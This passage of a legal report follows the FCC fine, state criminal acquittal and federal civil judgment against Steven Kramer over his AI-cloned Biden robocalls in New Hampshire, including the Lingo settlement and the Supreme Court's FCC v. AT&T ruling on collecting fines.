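The settlement also requires a compliance plan, which lasts three years unless further violations extend it. Lingo may now give an A only when it supplied the caller's number itself. That rule would have ruled out an A for Sullivan's number, which came from US Cellular. Lingo must also collect documents on business customers that connect their own phone systems to its network, including proof of their legal name and address. It must confirm that no court or agency has made a final finding that these customers broke robocall laws. It cannot accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for carrying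 calls.

These terms bind only Lingo, so they didn't give other phone companies the general standard that Simington wanted. The State AG Task Force (2025), a group of 51 attorneys general, later sent Lingo a second warning letter saying that suspected illegal robocalls were still passing through its network. The group used data from ZipDX, which had identified 120 suspicious calls in six months, 91% of them to numbers on the national Do Not Call list.

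Lingo had given all 120 calls a C-level attestation, which is consistent with the new limit on A-level attestations. But a phone company can truthfully state that it doesn't know the caller and still carry an illegal call. The 120 calls are too few to show whether Lingo's traffic had improved overall.

### Whether Kramer has to pay

In a statement issued with the final order, Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, told people who make such calls that "we will find you and you will pay." Kramer has said he will not pay the fine.

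Kramer had 30 days to pay the fine. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Justice Department would be enlisted to collect the money after that, but the FCC wrote in its order only that it "may" refer the case. A web search found no report that Kramer had paid or that the department had sued him, though either could have gone unreported.

The Justice Department has sued over an unpaid robocall fine before. Law360's *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller* describes its case against a white supremacist in Montana who made thousands of racist calls.

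While Kramer's fine was outstanding, a separate dispute put the FCC's system of fines in doubt. In 2024 the agency had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued in court that fining them without a jury trial violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees one in many civil cases. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fraud penalties through in-house proceedings.

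Appeals courts disagreed about FCC fines in 2025. One cancelled AT&T's fine because the FCC had "adjudged guilt, and levied punishment" before any jury could hear the case. Another upheld Verizon's fine because the company could have refused to pay and waited for a jury trial.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), holding that the agency may order fines without a jury because the orders do not oblige anybody to pay. The FCC cannot seize property to enforce an order, and an unpaid fine doesn't gather interest. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning, with a jury available. The FCC's findings carry no weight in that trial, and the defendant can challenge both its facts and its reading of the law. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because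 he would have returned the companies' money, which they had paid believing they had to.

The FCC can still impose fines like Kramer's, but he doesn't have to pay unless the government wins in court. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more people may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial, although the expense and the damage to their reputation could deter some. Kramer has less reason to care about the FCC's goodwill than a large phone company, which has to deal with the agency for years.

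This makes Lingo's $1 million penalty a firmer debt than Kramer's $6 million fine. In its settlement, Lingo agreed that the penalty was a debt, accepted interest on late payments and gave up any right to a new trial.

If the Justice Department sues Kramer, it will have his emails, his instructions to Voice Broadcasting and his recorded interview. The false number should be easy to prove, so he would probably dispute his intent. His acquittal on the state charges would not decide the federal case, which concerns a different offence and, as a civil suit, has a lower standard of proof.

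He could also argue that the caller ID service itself has to know the information is false, because Congress made it illegal to cause such a service to "knowingly transmit" false information. The FCC's rule instead depends on what the caller knew. A court would probably accept the FCC's reading, since a caller ID service seldom knows that a number is false and the law would otherwise apply to almost nobody.

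The Justice Department decides whether to sue. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) calls the department "the practical gateway to enforcement". The department may decline even a strong case if it has other priorities. It has until late September 2029 to sue Kramer.

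## Voter suppression and impersonation: the acquittal and the voters' lawsuit

New Hampshire charged Kramer under two election laws last amended in 2008 and 2009, long before anyone could clone a voice in an hour. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. That November, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters who had received the call and sued him.

### The two state offences

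The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression* defines voter suppression as "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by using fraudulent or misleading information. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly made the attempt, but they don't have to prove that it kept anyone from voting. The offence is a felony that carries up to seven years in prison.

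The other law, the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, applies to anyone who places a phone call and during it "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". The offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Kramer neither dialled the calls nor spoke on them, so the state alleged that he had committed the offence through his own conduct or that of someone for whom he was legally accountable.

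### From 26 charges to 22

Grand juries in four counties indicted Kramer in May 2024 on 13 counts of each offence. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), the charges concerned 13 residents who had received the call: five in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack. Each resident accounted for one felony and one misdemeanour, so the number of charges had little to do with the thousands of calls Kramer had ordered.

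At a hearing on 5 June 2024, the prosecutor, Brendan O'Donnell, asked for $10,000 in cash bail because Kramer travelled often and had homes in several states. Kramer's lawyer, Tom Reid, answered that his client had never missed a court date, according to Ramer (2024), in *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls creator makes first court appearance*. The court sided with O'Donnell.

The county cases later became a single trial in Belknap County Superior Court, with 11 counts of each offence. Neither New Hampshire Public Radio nor the Associated Press explained what had happened to the other four charges. Kramer still faced up to 88 years if he received the maximum sentence on every count and served the sentences consecutively.

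### The dispute over whether the primary was real

Much of the trial concerned a dispute between New Hampshire and the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party. At Biden's request, the DNC had taken away the state's traditional early place in the 2024 nominating calendar. New Hampshire voted early anyway, and the DNC threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the national convention, though it later relented. Biden did not campaign in the state or put his name on the ballot.

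Kramer's lawyers wanted to argue that the primary had therefore been a meaningless straw poll. Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to keep this argument from the jury as irrelevant and confusing. In March 2025 she refused, reasoning that what the DNC had done, and what Kramer made of it, could help show why he acted and what he intended. But she agreed to tell jurors that the state had held a presidential primary, as defined by law, on 23 January 2024, though they did not have to accept this.

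### The trial

The trial opened on 5 June 2025. Ramer reported in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that O'Donnell called the robocall "a brazen attack on the integrity" of the primary. To show that Kramer knew it was wrong, O'Donnell pointed to the payment through his father's account and to an invented client's name in an email to one of the companies that sent the calls. Kramer also had not contacted the authorities until the magician exposed him.

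Kathy Sullivan, whose phone number Kramer had used, testified that he called her months later. He told her he had picked her number because he knew she would go to the police and the press, and that he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, but she did not believe him.

The defence called David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state. Litterst reports in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused* that Scanlan said the primary elects delegates to the national convention, and that it "is on" the party whether to accept them. His testimony probably helped the prosecution at least as much as the defence, because it separated the state's election from the party's decision about what to do with the result.

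Kramer testified the next day. He said that people had often phoned him about using AI in campaigns, and that the lack of regulation worried him enough to make a New Year's resolution. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden says he has no regrets*. He denied trying to influence an election, saying he did not consider the primary a real one. When Reid asked whether he had done anything illegal, he replied, "I'm positive I did not."

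The defence made five main arguments, each of which put a different part of the charges in doubt:

| Defence argument | Charge | Element in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The DNC had not sanctioned the primary | Voter suppression | Whether Kramer knowingly tried to stop people from "voting" |
| The message told nobody not to vote | Voter suppression | Whether he tried to "prevent or deter" anyone |
| The call was "opinion and commentary" on the DNC's decision | Voter suppression | Whether the information was deceptive or misleading |
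| The message did not name Biden | Impersonation | Whether anyone was falsely represented as a candidate |
| Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary | Impersonation | Whether Biden was a "candidate for office" |

The straw poll argument was stronger on Kramer's intent than on whether the primary was an election. People who marked ballots that day were voting, whatever the DNC did with their delegates. But if Kramer sincerely believed that no election was taking place, he might not have been knowingly trying to keep people from voting in one. His own script weakened that argument, because it began by announcing the "New Hampshire Presidential Preference Primary" and told people to save their votes.

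"Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday" is also hard to hear as anything but advice to stay home, and the first half-dozen prosecution witnesses took it that way. Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received the call, asked, "How else would one take it?" The opinion argument is also weak, because the recording never mentioned the DNC and presented Kramer's supposed commentary as Biden's.

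On impersonation, the missing name seems a minor point, since the cloned voice was meant to identify Biden without one. Biden's status as a candidate was a more serious problem for the state. He was running for re-election as president but had not entered the New Hampshire primary, and the impersonation law does not define "candidate for office" or address write-ins.

### The acquittal

The jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges on 13 June 2025. Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but the jurors gave no reasons. The verdict means only that the state failed to prove at least one element of each charge beyond a reasonable doubt. It does not identify which element, or make similar calls legal.

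Attorney General John Formella thanked the jury and said his office would keep enforcing election laws and working on the challenges that AI poses to them, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

### The voters' lawsuit

On 14 March 2024, before the indictments, the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages people to vote, filed a civil suit in federal court against Kramer, Lingo and Life Corporation. Its co-plaintiffs were its New Hampshire branch and three voters, James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich. They added Voice Broadcasting as a defendant in May.

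None of the three voters fell for the call, and all three went on to vote. Fieseher first assumed that it came from Biden's campaign, then hung up after 15 or 20 seconds, according to CyberScoop's *New Hampshire voters sue operative, companies behind Biden AI robocall*. Marashio thought the voice sounded genuine but recognized the fraud because she knew that people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

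They could sue anyway, because their four claims did not require a lost vote:

- Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, or attempting to.
- The TCPA restricts calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice.
- One New Hampshire law requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying.
- Another New Hampshire law forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a call about a candidate or party.

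The two New Hampshire laws fit the robocall much more easily than the laws in the criminal case did. It did not matter under these two laws whether Biden was a declared candidate, if the call contained information about him and came from somebody else.

### Whether a deceptive call can intimidate

The Voting Rights Act claim was the most contested. The companies argued that the calls were at most deceptive rather than intimidating, and that only the government could sue under Section 11(b). The Coolidge Reagan Foundation, an outside group, filed a brief against the claim in October 2024.

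The U.S. Department of Justice supported the voters on both legal questions but took no view on the facts. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2024), filed that July, the department argued that a deceptive message can also be intimidating. It said the test is whether a reasonable voter who knows the context would feel intimidated, threatened or coerced. Under that test, nobody has to prove that the caller meant to frighten people or that any particular voter felt afraid.

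The department suggested that courts count a robocall's warning of bad consequences towards intimidation, along with the use of a familiar speaker who makes the warning believable. Timing matters because officials have little chance to correct a false message just before an election. Courts can also consider whom the caller targeted and the historical background.

The New Hampshire call had the familiar speaker and the timing, but its warning was weaker. The department relied heavily on the case against Wohl and Burkman, whose robocall threatened voters with arrest. Kramer's recording made no such threat. At most, "save your vote" implied that anyone who voted on Tuesday would lose the chance to vote in November.

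Courtney Hostetler, a lawyer for the voters, told CyberScoop, "That's a scary call to get." It may have scared some people, but others who believed it could have calmly stayed home, thinking that was sensible, and that is hard to call coercion. The better argument for the voters is that losing a vote is a real penalty, and that falsely threatening it puts pressure on people even when the threat is made calmly.

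On 26 March 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claims against Life and Voice Broadcasting. It held that the complaint plausibly described an attempt "to intimidate or coerce the recipients into not voting". The plaintiffs would still have had to prove their allegations at trial. The next day the court refused a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that the plaintiffs had wanted in place before the November 2024 election.

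### How the lawsuit ended

No trial took place. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo on the day of the March ruling, in what their lawyers at Free Speech For People describe as a settlement. In late May, the court approved a second settlement, with Life and Voice Broadcasting. Those two companies agreed to a compliance plan to prevent similar robocalls, according to the League of Women Voters.

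That left Kramer, who never answered the complaint. The court had entered a default against him in August 2024, so it would treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, but it still had to decide whether the alleged conduct broke the law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc concluded that it did, on all four claims. Nobody objected, and Judge Steven McAuliffe approved her recommendations in an order on 20 November 2025.

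The court awarded each voter $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly and willfully. It took the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence of that. The Voting Rights Act claim added no money. The plaintiffs had originally sought $500 per call, or almost $5 million for nearly 10,000 calls.

The TCPA claim might have faced more opposition at a trial. The plaintiffs relied on the rule for home phone lines, which has an exemption for non-commercial calls. Kramer may not have qualified, because his message did not identify him. He was not there to claim the exemption, and Saint-Marc did not discuss it.

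The court also permanently barred Kramer from using false caller ID for election calls or misrepresenting where they come from, anywhere in the country. He also may not send automated election calls that convincingly fake someone's speech without that person's express consent. The consent requirement protects people whose voices are copied, which the TCPA does not do, but the order binds only Kramer.

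Kramer said he would not pay. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email that Insurance Journal (2025) quoted. But the court entered the default more than nine months before his acquittal, after he had ignored the lawsuit for months.

The decision is a fairly weak precedent, though Caren Short of the League called it "critical" in a story republished by First Amendment Watch. Courts disagree about whether private parties can sue under Section 11(b), and Saint-Marc assumed that they can without deciding the question. The March ruling is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies had argued against it, but it does not bind other courts either.

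### Why the results differed

Kramer admitted arranging the calls, yet he received a federal fine, a criminal acquittal and a civil judgment. The three proceedings asked different questions of different people:

| | FCC fine | State prosecution | Voters' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main issue | False caller ID with intent to defraud or harm | Knowing voter suppression; impersonating a candidate | Voter intimidation; unlawful recorded calls; hidden or false origin |
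| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not, with the facts conceded by default |
| Decision-maker | FCC commissioners | Jury | Federal judge |
| Kramer's response | None to the formal notice | Full defence | None |
| Result | $6 million fine | Acquittal on 22 counts | $22,500 and an injunction |

The legal elements alone could explain the difference. The caller ID showing Sullivan's number was false whether or not the DNC recognized the primary, and using her number harmed her whether or not Biden was a candidate. Kramer's best arguments in the criminal trial would have been little help against the spoofing charge or the New Hampshire law on misrepresenting a call's origin.

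Saint-Marc explained that the acquittal did not block the civil claims, which arose under different statutes and needed less proof. A person can think both that Kramer probably meant to keep people from voting and that the state had not proved it beyond a reasonable doubt, without contradiction.

Kramer contested the case in full only before the jurors in Belknap County, so the fine and the judgment should not be counted as two rejections of his defence. He gave the FCC an interview but did not answer its formal allegations, and he ignored the lawsuit altogether.
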